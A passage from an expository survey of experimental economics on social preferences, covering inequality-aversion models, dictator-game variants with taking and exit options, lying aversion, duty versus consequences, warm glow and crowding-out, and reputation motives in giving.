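The remaining 57% came close to one of these rules. When they are grouped with the rule they most resembled, 47.2% of all subjects were selfish, 30.4% were equal-splitters and 22.4% were total-maximisers.

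Andreoni and Miller described the inexact students with a constant-elasticity function, a standard tool for modelling how consumers trade one good for another. If x is the giver's money and y is the partner's, utility is

U = (w·xᵏ + (1 − w)·yᵏ)^(1/k)

The weight w measures selfishness, and when w is 1, only the giver's money counts. The exponent k measures how readily the giver trades one person's money for the other's. When k is 1, utility is a weighted sum. As k falls towards minus infinity, utility comes to depend only on the smaller payoff.

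The table gives the estimates for the inexact students and the gifts that these numbers imply.

| Closest rule | w | k | Gift when $1 gives $1 | Gift when $1 gives $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | 5% | 13% |
| Equal-splitting | 0.654 | −0.350 | 38% | 34% |
| Total-maximising | 0.576 | 0.669 | 28% | 62% |

Unlike the linear functions, this one predicts gifts between zero and half the money. It also distinguishes between people who behave alike in an ordinary dictator game. When the value of a gift doubles, people whose preferences are close to equal splitting give slightly less, because a smaller gift now does the same good, while those close to maximising the total more than double their gifts.

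The model's weakness is that utility always rises with the partner's money, so nobody would ever reject an ultimatum offer. Andreoni and Miller checked for jealousy by giving 34 of the students and their partners fixed numbers of tokens and letting the students decide what each token was worth, from zero to ten cents. In one case, the student had 10 tokens and the partner had 130. At ten cents a token they would earn $1 and $13, and at six cents, 60 cents and $7.80.

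Eight of the 34 students reduced the value at least once, so some people will give up money to reduce what others get. But the linear inequality-aversion function predicts that many more would do so. If each token is worth v cents, the student's utility is 10v − α × 120v, which is highest at v = 0 for anyone with an α above 1/12. Fehr and Schmidt's distribution of α implies that 70% of people would reduce the tokens' value to zero, wiping out both payments, but only one student ever did.

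### Helping people who already have more

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin thought that the usual games had exaggerated people's dislike of inequality. A responder who rejects a low offer reduces inequality, but also punishes the proposer, and the ultimatum game offers no way to do one without the other. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley and published the results in 2002. Their utility function has two weights, depending on who has more:

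- if the chooser is ahead, u = (1 − ρ) × own money + ρ × other's money;
- if the chooser is behind, u = (1 − σ) × own money + σ × other's money.

Fehr and Schmidt's function is a special case in which ρ equals β and σ equals −α. A negative σ means the chooser wants to lower the payoff of someone who has more. Charness and Rabin use the term "social-welfare preferences" for the case where both weights are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ. Someone with these preferences wants everyone to have more money but cares most about whoever has least.

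These preferences clearly diverge when a person must choose either 400 units of experimental money for each player, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person. Someone averse to inequality would never pay 25 units to end up with less than the other person, yet about half of the participants did. When the chooser could keep 400 and still give the other person 750, 31% chose 400 each.

Participants also chose between nothing for either person and a split that gave them 200 and the other person 800. An ultimatum responder offered a fifth of the money faces the same choice, but here no proposer had made the offer. All 36 participants chose the split. This suggests that people reject ultimatum offers partly to punish the proposer. The evidence is limited, though, because only 9% chose nothing for either person in a version where the other player had first passed up an equal split.

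Charness and Rabin compared the theories by counting how many of 232 choices in the seven two-person dictator games were consistent with each one. A choice counted as consistent if any values of ρ and σ that the theory permitted could produce it. This measure favors flexible theories, so they also compared the theories using only the choices where a theory permitted a single option.

| Preferences | Weights | Consistent choices | Consistent when only one option was permitted |
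|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | both zero | 68% | 64% |
| Competitive | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 | 60% | 53% |
| Inequality-averse | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | 75% | 46% |
| Social welfare | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | 97% | 87% |

The 97% overstates how well social-welfare preferences predict behaviour, because they were consistent with either option in 170 of the 232 choices. Social-welfare preferences still did best on the stricter measure, where inequality aversion did worse than selfishness. All of these figures depend on which games the researchers included.

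Charness and Rabin then estimated a single pair of weights on the other player's money from 903 choices, including some in games where the other player had moved first. The weight was about 0.42 when the chooser was ahead and almost exactly zero when the chooser was behind. A simple model, in which people care only about those who have less than they do, fitted the data about as well as either inequality aversion or social-welfare preferences.

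These weights also have problems. Because the function is linear, a dictator with a ρ of 0.42 would keep all $10. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that people with social-welfare preferences never reject an ultimatum offer, because rejection makes both players poorer. Their full model therefore includes a third parameter, which lowers the weight on people who have behaved badly.

Other researchers also found that the role of inequality aversion had been overstated. Capraro and colleagues report that Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) found that a mixture of selfishness, concern for the total and concern for the worst-off person best explained how people chose between divisions of money. Fehr and Schmidt's function explained the choices better than Bolton and Ockenfels's, but only because it often made the same predictions as concern for the worst-off.

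### Later estimates

Researchers have good evidence that no single set of weights describes everyone. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk sorted participants into types statistically, without deciding beforehand what each type would want. They found strongly altruistic people, moderately altruistic people and a small group who disliked having less than others, but no purely selfish type.

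This seems to conflict with the 22.7% of students who never gave anything in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. But Andreoni and Miller had warned that some of those students might give if giving were cheap enough. Someone who puts a small positive weight on other people's money looks selfish until each dollar they give up brings others many dollars.

Stanley and colleagues found weights of about that size. Their participants repeatedly chose between two divisions of money, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. The researchers compared 526 possible utility functions, many with separate terms for altruism and for each kind of inequality. Most participants put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. Leaving inequality aside, such a person would give up a dollar only if the stranger gained more than about $9, whereas the most a stranger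 could gain per dollar in Andreoni and Miller's experiment was $4.

Participants' sensitivity to inequality grew faster than the gap itself, which fits the change Fehr and Schmidt had suggested making to their model to explain small gifts. But participants disliked being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. When Stanley and colleagues asked participants to predict others' choices, they expected others to mind being behind more, as Fehr and Schmidt had.

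### The same person in different games

People can differ and still each have a stable utility function. Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing for this stability by estimating each participant's weights, α and β, from one experiment and using them to predict that person's behaviour in others.

Capraro and colleagues describe a large 2018 experiment in which Jonathan Chapman and colleagues compared eight standard measures of prosocial behaviour in the same people. The measures fell into three groups, corresponding to altruism, punishment and inequality aversion, and the groups were almost unrelated to one another. If one set of weights determined all eight measures, they should all have been related. Chapman and colleagues concluded that no payoff-based preferences fit this pattern.

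The independence of altruism and punishment is not much of a problem for Fehr and Schmidt's model, which uses β to explain gifts and α to explain rejections. It is more damaging that punishment is also independent of inequality aversion, because in the model people punish out of dislike for being behind. Measurement error could hide some of the connection, but it would also have weakened the links within each group. An α estimated from the offers a person rejects may therefore be a poor measure of how much that person dislikes inequality when there is nobody to punish.

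## Choices that no function of payoffs can explain

A new utility formula can correct some of the wrong predictions described so far, but other experimental results conflict with every payoff-based utility function.

### What all payoff-based functions have in common

A payoff-based function assigns one number to each division of money. If a dictator ends up with $7 and the recipient with $3, the number is the same whether the dictator shared gladly, shared grudgingly or lied. If people chose by such a function, they would make the same choice in any two tasks that offer the same divisions of money.

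It also follows that adding an option cannot make an existing option more popular. Suppose a dictator may give anything from nothing to $5, and she gives $2. Now suppose she may also take $1 from the recipient. She will take the dollar if she likes that best, and otherwise she will still give $2. She has no reason to switch to giving nothing, because her utility from giving $2 is at least as high. In a large group, the share of people who give nothing can fall when taking becomes possible, but it cannot rise.

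A person's ranking of two options is menu-dependent if adding or removing a third option changes it. The economist Amartya Sen found examples in everyday manners. Utility functions based only on payoffs cannot explain menu dependence, whether the person is selfish, generous or envious. A few inconsistent choices are weak evidence of it, however, because people make mistakes and may choose differently on different days when they are indifferent between two options.

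### The option to take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave student dictators $10 and their recipients $5. In the standard version, dictators could pass on up to $5. In a second version they could also take $1 from the recipient, and in a third they could take up to $5. A fourth had the same options as the third, but both players first earned their money by spending half an hour preparing letters for a charity.

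| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In the standard version, 29% of dictators gave nothing. When they could take $1, 65% either gave nothing or took the dollar. Capraro and colleagues put the share who took it at about 20%, which leaves around 45% who gave exactly nothing. So a larger share of dictators gave nothing after List added a more selfish option.

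With so few dictators, the rise from 29% to 45% could easily be chance, but the fall in giving from 71% to 35% is much less likely to be. Payoffs alone could explain that fall only if many dictators liked both an equal split of $7.50 each and an $11 to $4 split in their own favour more than the $10 to $5 split in between. None of the functions described earlier produces this ranking. Under inequality aversion, for example, anyone who gives money to narrow the gap likes taking least of the three. Even this ranking would explain only part of the fall, since the share of givers fell by 36 percentage points but only about 20% of dictators took the dollar.

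The last two rows of the table also conflict with payoff-based utility, because the possible divisions of money were the same in both. Most dictators took money when nobody had earned it, but only 13 of 47 did so when both players had worked. Of those 47, 66% neither gave nor took.

List compared different groups of people, so the data do not show any one person changing their mind. This is a reasonable test of the theory if the groups are alike to begin with, but 24 dictators is a small sample. In *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) ran a similar comparison online with 430 dictators from the general adult population of Denmark. Each dictator provisionally had 200 kroner and each recipient had 100, about $50 per pair. The share of dictators who gave something was 73.9% when they could only give, and 33.9% when they could also take up to 100 kroner.

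Perhaps dictators who had the option to take inferred that all the money was really theirs. Cappelen and colleagues checked this by having some pairs earn the money first. Each player received 150 kroner for the same counting task, so both had an equal claim, but the share of givers still fell from 70.8% to 35.6% when dictators could take. Because these dictators could take everything the recipient had, a taste for "all or half" might account for some of the fall. List's $1 version is less open to that explanation.

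A more troubling possibility is that participants treat the list of options as a hint about what the experimenter wants. If they can only give, the experimenter seems to be asking for a gift, whereas an option to take seems to permit taking. *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) found that the option to take could reverse people's generosity, and concluded that giving in these games may be an artefact of the experiment. The Danish participants had little reason to impress anyone, since they played over the internet and only the national statistics office could connect their codes to their names, but the options could still have influenced them as a hint.

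This objection weakens the inference that dictators were acting on a moral principle, but payoff-based utility still can't explain their choices, because a hint is not a payoff. List suggests that the options change which social norm people apply, and researchers later tested this idea by asking people how appropriate each act was. Giving nothing is the meanest choice when dictators can only give, but it looks restrained when they can also take the recipient's money.

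### Paying to leave the game

People who give because they like the result should welcome the chance to give. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this with 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University. Each wrote down how to divide $10 with someone in the same room. Before the recipients heard anything about the game, the experimenters unexpectedly offered each dictator $9 to leave it. If a dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and would never learn there had been money to divide.

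Eleven of the 40 dictators took the $9 and left. A selfish person should have stayed and kept $10. Someone who cared about the recipient could have stayed, kept $9 and given the other dollar away. Fehr and Schmidt's function does not explain leaving either, because it assigns 10 − 10β to keeping everything and 9 − 9β to leaving, which is less whenever β is below 1.

A second experiment ruled out even a payoff-based function contrived to fit the earlier choices. Such a function would have to describe people who would rather destroy a dollar than be $10 ahead of the recipient, but who also dislike giving the recipient that dollar. In the second experiment, some dictators played the same game as before, and 9 of 21 left. Others played a private version in which any gift reached the recipient with a note describing it as an extra payment for their time. These recipients would never know that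 someone had decided how much to give them. Only 1 of 24 left the private game, although every choice in it paid both people exactly what it paid in the ordinary version.

Dictators in the private game received the same offer to leave as the other group, so the difference between the groups also can't be explained by some people accepting any option an experimenter offers. A wish to escape a hard decision doesn't explain it either, because all the dictators had already decided on a gift, and the private decision was just as hard.

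Across the two ordinary versions, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something left instead. Dana and colleagues think such people give because the recipient expects it. Suppose a dictator believes the recipient expects $5, and each dollar of shortfall bothers her as much as losing 40 cents would. Giving a dollar would relieve only 40 cents' worth of discomfort, so if she stays, she keeps all $10, which feels like having $8. She therefore prefers to leave quietly with $9.

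Some dictators were willing to give even in the private game, where 13 of the 24 gave something and the average gift was $1.79. The average planned gift in the comparison group was $2.67, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance.

Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber (2012) let people leave a dictator game with the full amount. Selfish people may leave, since they lose nothing by it, so the revealing choices are those of people who would otherwise share. A person who keeps $7 and gives $3 when she has to play must prefer that division to $10 for herself and nothing for the recipient. Leaving produces the division she likes less, yet Capraro and colleagues report that some dictators share if they must play but leave if they can. Lazear and colleagues called them "reluctant sharers".

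A telephone experiment from 1973 suggests that people also behave this way outside the laboratory. Samuel Gaertner had a caller with an African American accent phone white Americans, claim to have dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and ask them to call a tow truck. According to Dana and colleagues, liberals were more likely than conservatives to help when he asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. People who wanted the caller to get help would have stayed on the line to find out what he needed.

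### Telling the truth at a cost

In 2005 Uri Gneezy compared the sender-receiver game with a dictator game that had the same payoffs. Option B always paid the sender more and the receiver less than Option A, so a sender who recommended B was lying. The dictators chose between the options directly, without sending a message.

Receivers followed the advice about 80% of the time, and senders expected roughly that. Gneezy therefore gave each dictator's choice an 80% chance of taking effect. Lying and choosing B then led to the same gamble over the same sums, so any payoff-based function predicts that people will lie as often as they choose B.

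| A pays (sender, receiver) | B pays (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

Far fewer people lied to get the selfish result than chose it outright. Some truthful senders may have been selfish people who expected the receiver to do the opposite of their advice. If as many as 20% of senders reasoned this way, that could explain most of the gap in the second row but only about half of the gap in the third.

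Senders lied less when the lie cost the receiver $10 than when it cost $1. Dictators responded to the receiver's loss in the same way, so the change may have nothing to do with lying. People might weigh the harm a lie does against its benefit, but Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik argued in 2009 that the data also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the result. If half of people never lie, the dictators' choices imply that 33%, 21% and 45% of senders would lie in the three versions, which is not far from the actual rates.

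#### Reports of die rolls

The die-roll task is a separate test. Someone who rolled a two and someone who rolled a six can choose from the same payments, so if utility depended only on payoffs, the roll would not affect what they report.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each point pays a dollar, people would earn $3.50 on average by reporting honestly and $6 by always reporting the highest number. Their actual reports would earn them about $4.10 on average.

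The simplest way to model an aversion to lying is to subtract a fixed penalty c from the utility of any lie. A person who rolled a one can gain $5 by reporting a six, so she lies if c is below $5. But in this model anyone who lies should report a six, and in practice people report both fives and sixes more often than chance would predict. A penalty that grows with the size of the lie can explain the extra fives, but not why people lie less when the experimenter can see the true number, since the lie is just as large either way.

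Abeler and colleagues compared many such models and ran new experiments to tell them apart. Changing what participants believed about other people's reports had little effect on their own, which counts against the idea that people lie because they think everyone else does. People who had drawn a low number were more likely to claim a high one when high numbers were drawn more often. This makes sense if they worry about being suspected of lying, because a high report is then more believable.

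The models that survived combine a dislike of lying with a dislike of looking like a liar. In one simple version, the utility of reporting the number r is

r − c·L − θ·s(r)

where L is 1 if the report is a lie and 0 if it is true, s(r) is the share of liars among the people who report r, and θ is how much the person minds being taken for one of them. Suppose two thirds of the people who report a six are lying, a quarter of those who report a five are, and nobody who reports a one is. Someone who rolled a one has a c of $1 and a θ of $4. A six is worth 6 − 1 − 2.67 = 2.33 to her, a five is worth 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 and the truth is worth 1, so she reports a five. With a c of $4, she would tell the truth.

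Without θ in the formula, nobody would settle for a five, and without c, people who look equally suspicious would have no reason to prefer the truth. Neither term is money that anyone receives.

### Choices that may never take effect

Looking bad to others is a consequence of an act, though not a monetary one. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, looked for deontological motives, which concern the act itself rather than its consequences. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought the duty not to lie held even when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding.

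Their method was to vary the chance that a choice has any consequences. Suppose a woman decides how much of $10 to give to a charity. With probability π her decision takes effect, so that she gives d dollars and keeps 10 − d. Otherwise the charity receives a fixed amount k, whatever she decided. If she cares only about who ends up with what, her expected utility is

π·u(10 − d, d) + (1 − π)·u(10 − k, k)

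The second part does not contain d, so her decision cannot affect it. The first part is her ordinary utility from the gift multiplied by π, and multiplying by a positive constant does not change which gift is best. If she would give $2 when her decision is certain to count, she should also give $2 when it has a 1% chance of counting. A lower chance reduces the expected cost of giving and the expected good the gift does by the same proportion.

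Chen and Schonger proved this result from stochastic dominance, a much weaker assumption than expected utility. The result can therefore still apply to the many people who violate expected utility in cases like Allais's. Roughly, stochastic dominance means that shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one never makes a gamble worse. If a woman prefers the outcome of giving $2 to the outcome of giving $5, she should prefer a 10% chance of the first to a 10% chance of the second when the other 90% is the same.

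A sense of duty can make a person's gift depend on the chance that her decision takes effect. Someone who thinks she ought to give half, or $5, might have a utility equal to her own money minus (5 − d)²/8, where d is the gift she writes down in dollars. She gives up the money only if the decision takes effect, but she fails in her duty as soon as she writes down less than $5. Her best gift is 5 − 4π dollars, where π is the chance that the decision takes effect. She gives $1 if it is certain to take effect, $3 if the chance is one half and $4 if it is one quarter.

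Someone whose duty has lexical priority, meaning that no amount of money can outweigh it, would also give the same amount at every probability. The method therefore detects only people who trade duty off against consequences. If everyone in a group gave the same amount at every probability, they could all be people who put duty first, or people with no sense of duty.

#### The envelopes and the shredder

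Chen and Schonger ran the experiment in Zurich with 264 people, most of whom had 20 Swiss francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. Each participant sealed a decision in an envelope, knowing that it had either a 3/16 or a 15/16 chance of taking effect. After a public spin of a wheel, the experimenters shredded the envelopes that did not count. Nobody else, including the experimenters, could learn what those participants had written.

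People gave an average of 38% when their decision was unlikely to count and 25% when it was likely to count. Shredding removes the wish to impress anyone as a motive, but it destroys data, leaving only 71 envelopes to open. In the main analysis, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between 5% and 10% of the time.

In a larger online experiment, 902 people each decided how much of 50 cents to give to the Red Cross. Those whose decision was certain to count gave 18% on average, while those whose decision had only a 1% chance of counting chose to give 27%. This result is statistically stronger, but the difference is less than 5 cents. The experimenters could also see every decision, whether or not it took effect, so people could have chosen a generous amount to impress them.

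Participants might have cared about what the charity would receive on average, a concern about fair chances rather than duty. Chen and Schonger tested for this by varying the fixed amount the charity gets when the decision doesn't count. If that amount is zero, a lower chance of counting reduces the charity's average income, so a person who wants to keep that income steady should give more. If it is the full sum, the same person should give less. In Zurich, people gave more under both arrangements when their decision was less likely to count.

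People in Zurich spent about as long on the decision however likely it was to count. This suggests that they also weren't just thinking less carefully when the decision probably wouldn't matter and falling back on a generous habit.

Evidence from hypothetical choices is less supportive. If duty matters more as consequences diminish, people should be most generous when no money is at stake. Espín and Jorrat (2025) compared real and hypothetical dictator games online with 1,195 participants and found no significant difference in selfishness when the stakes were £1. The comparison with the Zurich participants is imperfect because they made binding decisions, whereas people who say what they would do have not committed to doing it.

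To save money, researchers often ask participants for many decisions and pay for one picked at random, so each decision has only a small chance of counting. If Chen and Schonger are right, this method makes people look too generous. It doesn't distort purely selfish choices, but it lets a person with a sense of duty satisfy it at little expected cost.

#### Duty or self-image

Shredding an envelope hides its contents from everyone except the person who sealed it. She may have written a generous figure to think well of herself, which costs her little on average because she has only a 3/16 chance of paying.

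Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty conceptually. They note that self-image in economic models often depends on comparisons with other people, or works as an investment that brings later benefits, and that Kant's duty does neither. But their experiments do not separate the two motives, because a person who values feeling generous and a person who thinks she ought to give could write the same figure at every probability.

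Someone who judged herself strictly would take little pride in a promise she would probably never have to keep, because it is poor evidence of a generous character. She would therefore have less reason to promise more as the chance of having to pay fell. But people may not judge themselves so strictly. If they don't, they can enjoy feeling generous even when the envelope is shredded. That pleasure is itself a consequence, so a person who cares only about consequences could behave exactly as the participants in Zurich did.

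## Warm glow, self-image and reputation

Someone who gives to charity may care about what the charity achieves. She may also enjoy giving, want to think of herself as generous, or want others to think so. Economists began adding these private gains to the utility function because without them it made an odd prediction about taxes.

### Why a tax should replace gifts dollar for dollar

Suppose a donor cares about only two things: x, the money she spends on herself, and G, the total that a charity receives from everyone. Her income is w, other people give the charity R, and she gives g. Then x = w − g and G = R + g, and adding the two equations gives

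x + G = w + R

She cannot change the sum on the right-hand side, but she chooses g to split it between her own spending and the charity. If the government taxes her $1 and passes it to the charity, w falls by $1 and R rises by $1, so the sum stays the same. The split she liked best is still available, and she reaches it by giving $1 less.

If a donor's utility is ½ ln x + ½ ln G, where x is her own spending and G is the charity's total funding, she prefers an even split between the two. When her income is $40 and other donors give $10, she gives $15, leaving $25 for herself and $25 for the charity. If she is then taxed $1 and the money goes to the charity, she has $39, the charity has $11, and she gives $14, so both totals are still $25. Economists call this crowding-out, and here it is complete because her gift falls by the full amount of the tax. The argument requires only that she was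 already giving at least $1.

The same assumptions imply that hardly anyone gives to a large charity. The woman in the example stops giving once other people's gifts reach $40, and a national charity collects far more than that. Yet almost 70% of American households report giving, according to *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni, 2007).

### Adding the gift itself

*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) adds the donor's own gift, g, to a utility function that already includes her private consumption, x, and the charity's total donations, G. In the resulting function, u(x, G, g), her gift counts twice, once as part of the total and again as something she did. The extra benefit is known as warm glow, although Andreoni also meant it to cover guilt, sympathy and social pressure.

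Paying a tax produces no glow. If the donor cut her gift by the full dollar, x and G would return to their earlier levels, but g would be lower. When each further dollar of giving adds less glow than the last, a lower g makes giving another dollar more attractive, so she cuts her gift by less than the full dollar.

Suppose her utility is now 0.5 ln x + 0.4 ln G + 0.1 ln g. With the same $40 income and $10 from others, the $1 tax cuts her gift by 79 cents, from $16.43 to $15.64. If others give $60 instead, the tax cuts her gift by only 35 cents. An extra dollar does less for a well-funded charity, so warm glow makes up more of her reason for giving.

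We can therefore learn little about motives from a single measurement of crowding-out. A person who doesn't care about the charity's work but always gives away 80% of her income would cut her gift by 80 cents, almost the same amount as the woman who cares mostly about the work.

### Measured crowding-out

In a 1998 experiment by Gary Bolton and Elena Katok, some dictators started with $18 and their recipients with $2, while others had $15 and their recipients $5. If dictators cared only about the two final amounts, gifts in the second version would be $3 lower. Gifts actually fell by about 74% of that amount. Most laboratory estimates are also below 100%, but they range from 0% to 100%. Catherine Eckel and colleagues found both extremes in one study by changing how they described the tax.

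Outside the laboratory, crowding-out can be hard to see because governments and donors often respond to the same events, such as earthquakes. Abigail Payne corrected for this in 1998 and estimated that private gifts fell by about half of what the government gave. Later studies, which Andreoni summarises in NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, estimated the drop at about 75% for 8,000 American charities and close to 100% for 13,000 Canadian ones.

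Those numbers are weaker support for a model without warm glow than they seem, because about 70% of the American crowding-out arose from reduced fundraising by charities that received grants. Canadians who gave directly, rather than through events such as gala dinners, gave more after a grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality. Reviewers also disagree about the overall size of the effect. About two thirds of the estimates in one meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations*, were negative, whereas IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding-out.

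In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) found a more direct way to separate the motives. If donors care only about the charity's total, crowding-out is complete however much other people give. If warm glow matters too, crowding-out should shrink as others give more.

Researchers paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had burned. The student could spend part of an endowment on books for the child, and a foundation added a fixed amount. Nobody else was buying books for the child, so the student controlled the total. To imitate a tax, they moved $6 from the student's endowment to the foundation's gift.

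| Student's endowment | Foundation's gift | Crowding-out |
|---|---|---|
| $46, then $40 | $4, then $10 | 97% |
| $46, then $40 | $28, then $34 | 82% |

Only the first figure is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowding-out, so that comparison alone would have suggested that the students were pure altruists. The evidence for the decline is moderate, since chance would produce a drop this large about 7% of the time if crowding-out did not fall. The result was clearer in a related comparison, where the foundation gave more and the student's endowment stayed at $40. Students then cut their gifts by 64 cents per extra dollar at the low level and 42 cents at the high one.

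Judging by each student's six decisions, about 44% cared only about the child's books, 39% cared about both the books and warm glow, and 9% cared only about warm glow. For the average student, warm glow accounted for just 3% of the combined weight on the two motives, but the child had no other donor. Once other people had given about $62, warm glow would be practically the only reason for a student with the same preferences to give another dollar. A charity with millions of donors could therefore depend on warm glow even if most donors care far more about its work.

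Capraro and colleagues point out that every input of u(x, G, g) is still an amount of money. In a dictator game with fixed starting amounts, the gift is what the dictator started with minus what she keeps. Warm glow defined this way can't explain why adding an option to take $1 makes people less generous, why some people pay to leave the game, or why people refuse to tell profitable lies. It also assigns the same pleasure to a $10 gift whether the gift saves a life or accomplishes nothing.

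### Falling short of an ideal

Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg (2003), in *An Economic Model of Moral Motivation*, tied the pleasure of giving to a standard. People in their model like to think of themselves as socially responsible, and judge themselves by comparing what they do with what they think they ought to do. Utility is

U = u(x, l) + v(G) + I, where I = −a(e − e*)²

Here l is leisure, e is the effort a person puts into a public good, and e* is the morally ideal effort. I is self-image, which is highest when e equals e*, and a measures how much the person loses by missing the ideal. The person finds e* by asking which effort would bring the greatest total welfare if everyone made it.

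The model's main example is *dugnad*, a Norwegian tradition in which members of an organisation meet once or twice a year to do practical work. Suppose 20 households share a clean-up day. One household's work is worth $8 to each of the 20, or $160 in all, and each household values its free day at $100. If everyone works, each household gives up a free day worth $100 and gets $160 of benefits, so working is the ideal. A household that ignored self-image would stay at home, because its own work would bring it only $8 of benefits in return for the $100 free day. A household that minds falling short of the ideal will work if the discomfort of staying at home, a, is worth more than the $92 difference.

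Now the association charges absentees $60, enough to hire someone who does the job equally well. If everybody pays, each household gets the same $160 of benefits for $60 instead of $100. Paying is therefore the better rule for everyone to follow, and the ideal effort drops to zero. Households that used to work for nothing can stay at home without feeling guilty, and they are $40 better off.

A token charge of $10 has the opposite effect. It pays for only a sixth of a worker, so if everyone paid it, each household would gain about $17, compared with $60 if everyone worked. Working remains the ideal, and the charge adds a selfish reason to work. A household now works if a is above about $83.

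In this model, a large fee reduces volunteering by relieving people of a responsibility. The reduction does no harm in the example, because the cleaning still gets done and costs each household less.

An earlier version of the paper by Brekke and colleagues included survey data on recycling and community work that were consistent with the model. More striking evidence comes from Israeli day-care centres, where Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports that late pickups roughly doubled. Parents may have felt that the fine paid for the teachers' time. But lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, whereas the model predicts that the parents' ideal would return to punctuality. The model would need a further assumption to explain this, such as that parents had learned how little trouble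 lateness caused the centres.

The squared term also implies that doing more than the ideal damages one's self-image. Samahita (2013), in *Effect of effort on self-image*, doubted this, citing people who fly to poor countries to build schools when the same money would hire more local builders. If self-image keeps rising with effort, a household in the example would still turn up to work despite the $60 fee, provided its pride in working was worth more than $40.

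### Looking generous

Very few donors give anonymously, which is hard to explain if they care only about the result or their own conscience. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled people who want others to draw flattering conclusions from what they do. In slightly simplified notation, the utility of putting effort e into a good cause is

U = (v + m·y)·e − C(e) + s·[γ·E(v | e, y) − δ·E(m | e, y)]

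The first part is what the person gets from the act itself. She values doing good at v per unit of effort and money at m per dollar, and she receives a reward of y dollars per unit of effort. C(e) is her disutility from the effort.

The part in square brackets is her reputation. E(v | e, y) is the average v that observers would infer from seeing effort e at reward y, and E(m | e, y) is their corresponding estimate of how much she cares about money. The weight γ measures how much she wants to look public-spirited, and δ measures how much she wants not to look greedy. Reputation counts for more when s, the visibility of the act, is high.

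A reward can affect both a person's material payoff and her reputation. Suppose that nobody pays blood donors, and observers assume that every donor is kind. A clinic then offers a $2 voucher, and observers come to think that only half of donors are kind. If a donor values being thought certainly kind at $10, the voucher gives her $2 but lowers the value of her reputation by $5, so she may stop donating. If she donated in secret, the voucher could only encourage her.

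Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this prediction in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Participants could earn money for a charity by repeatedly pressing keyboard keys. Also paying the participants themselves made them work harder in private, but not when others would learn how much they had done.

The observer can also be the person herself. Bénabou and Tirole apply the formula to self-respect, assuming that people later remember what they did better than why they did it. Chen and Schonger's envelope experiment could not separate this kind of motive from duty.

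#### Why exactly half

In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (2009), James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim used a similar idea to explain why so many dictators give exactly half. The dictators in their model value money, dislike unequal splits to varying degrees, and want others to think they care about fairness.

If nobody were watching, people who cared more about fairness would give somewhat more, and gifts would be spread out below half. When others are watching, everyone has a reason to give extra to seem fairer than they are. But giving more than half is also unfair, so it doesn't show a stronger concern for fairness. People who care about fairness to quite different degrees therefore give exactly half. Gifts just below half are rare because someone who gave 45% would appear to care less about fairness than anyone who gave half.

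Andreoni and Bernheim then gave dictators an excuse for giving little. With some probability, a computer overrode the dictator's choice and gave the recipient a small fixed amount, and the recipient could not tell who had decided. As that probability rose, fewer dictators split the money equally and more gave exactly the computer's amount, whether that was nothing or $1. A dictator who wants only money has no reason to give the $1, but giving it makes her choice look like the computer's.

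### Avoiding the request

If people give partly to avoid looking mean, some would rather not be asked. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier sent fundraisers to several thousand homes near Chicago. Some households got a flyer on their door the day before, giving the hour of the visit. This let people who enjoy giving arrange to be home, and people who dread refusing arrange to be out.

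In a door-to-door fundraising experiment, a flyer announcing the visit reduced the share of households that opened the door by between 9% and 25%. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by between 28% and 42%, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing a fundraiser for a local charity felt as bad as losing $3.80. More than half of the giving remained even when households could easily opt out, so social pressure cannot have been the only motive.

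The NBER summary also describes an experiment in which Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hanna Trachtman got similar results at an American grocery store with two main entrances. Salvation Army volunteers rang bells at one or both entrances. When a volunteer at one door said "Please give today", traffic through the other door rose by 30%. Volunteers who rang the bell without speaking had no such effect. When volunteers stood at both doors, asking nearly doubled donations, so some of the shoppers who had switched doors would probably have given if asked.

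### Not wanting to know

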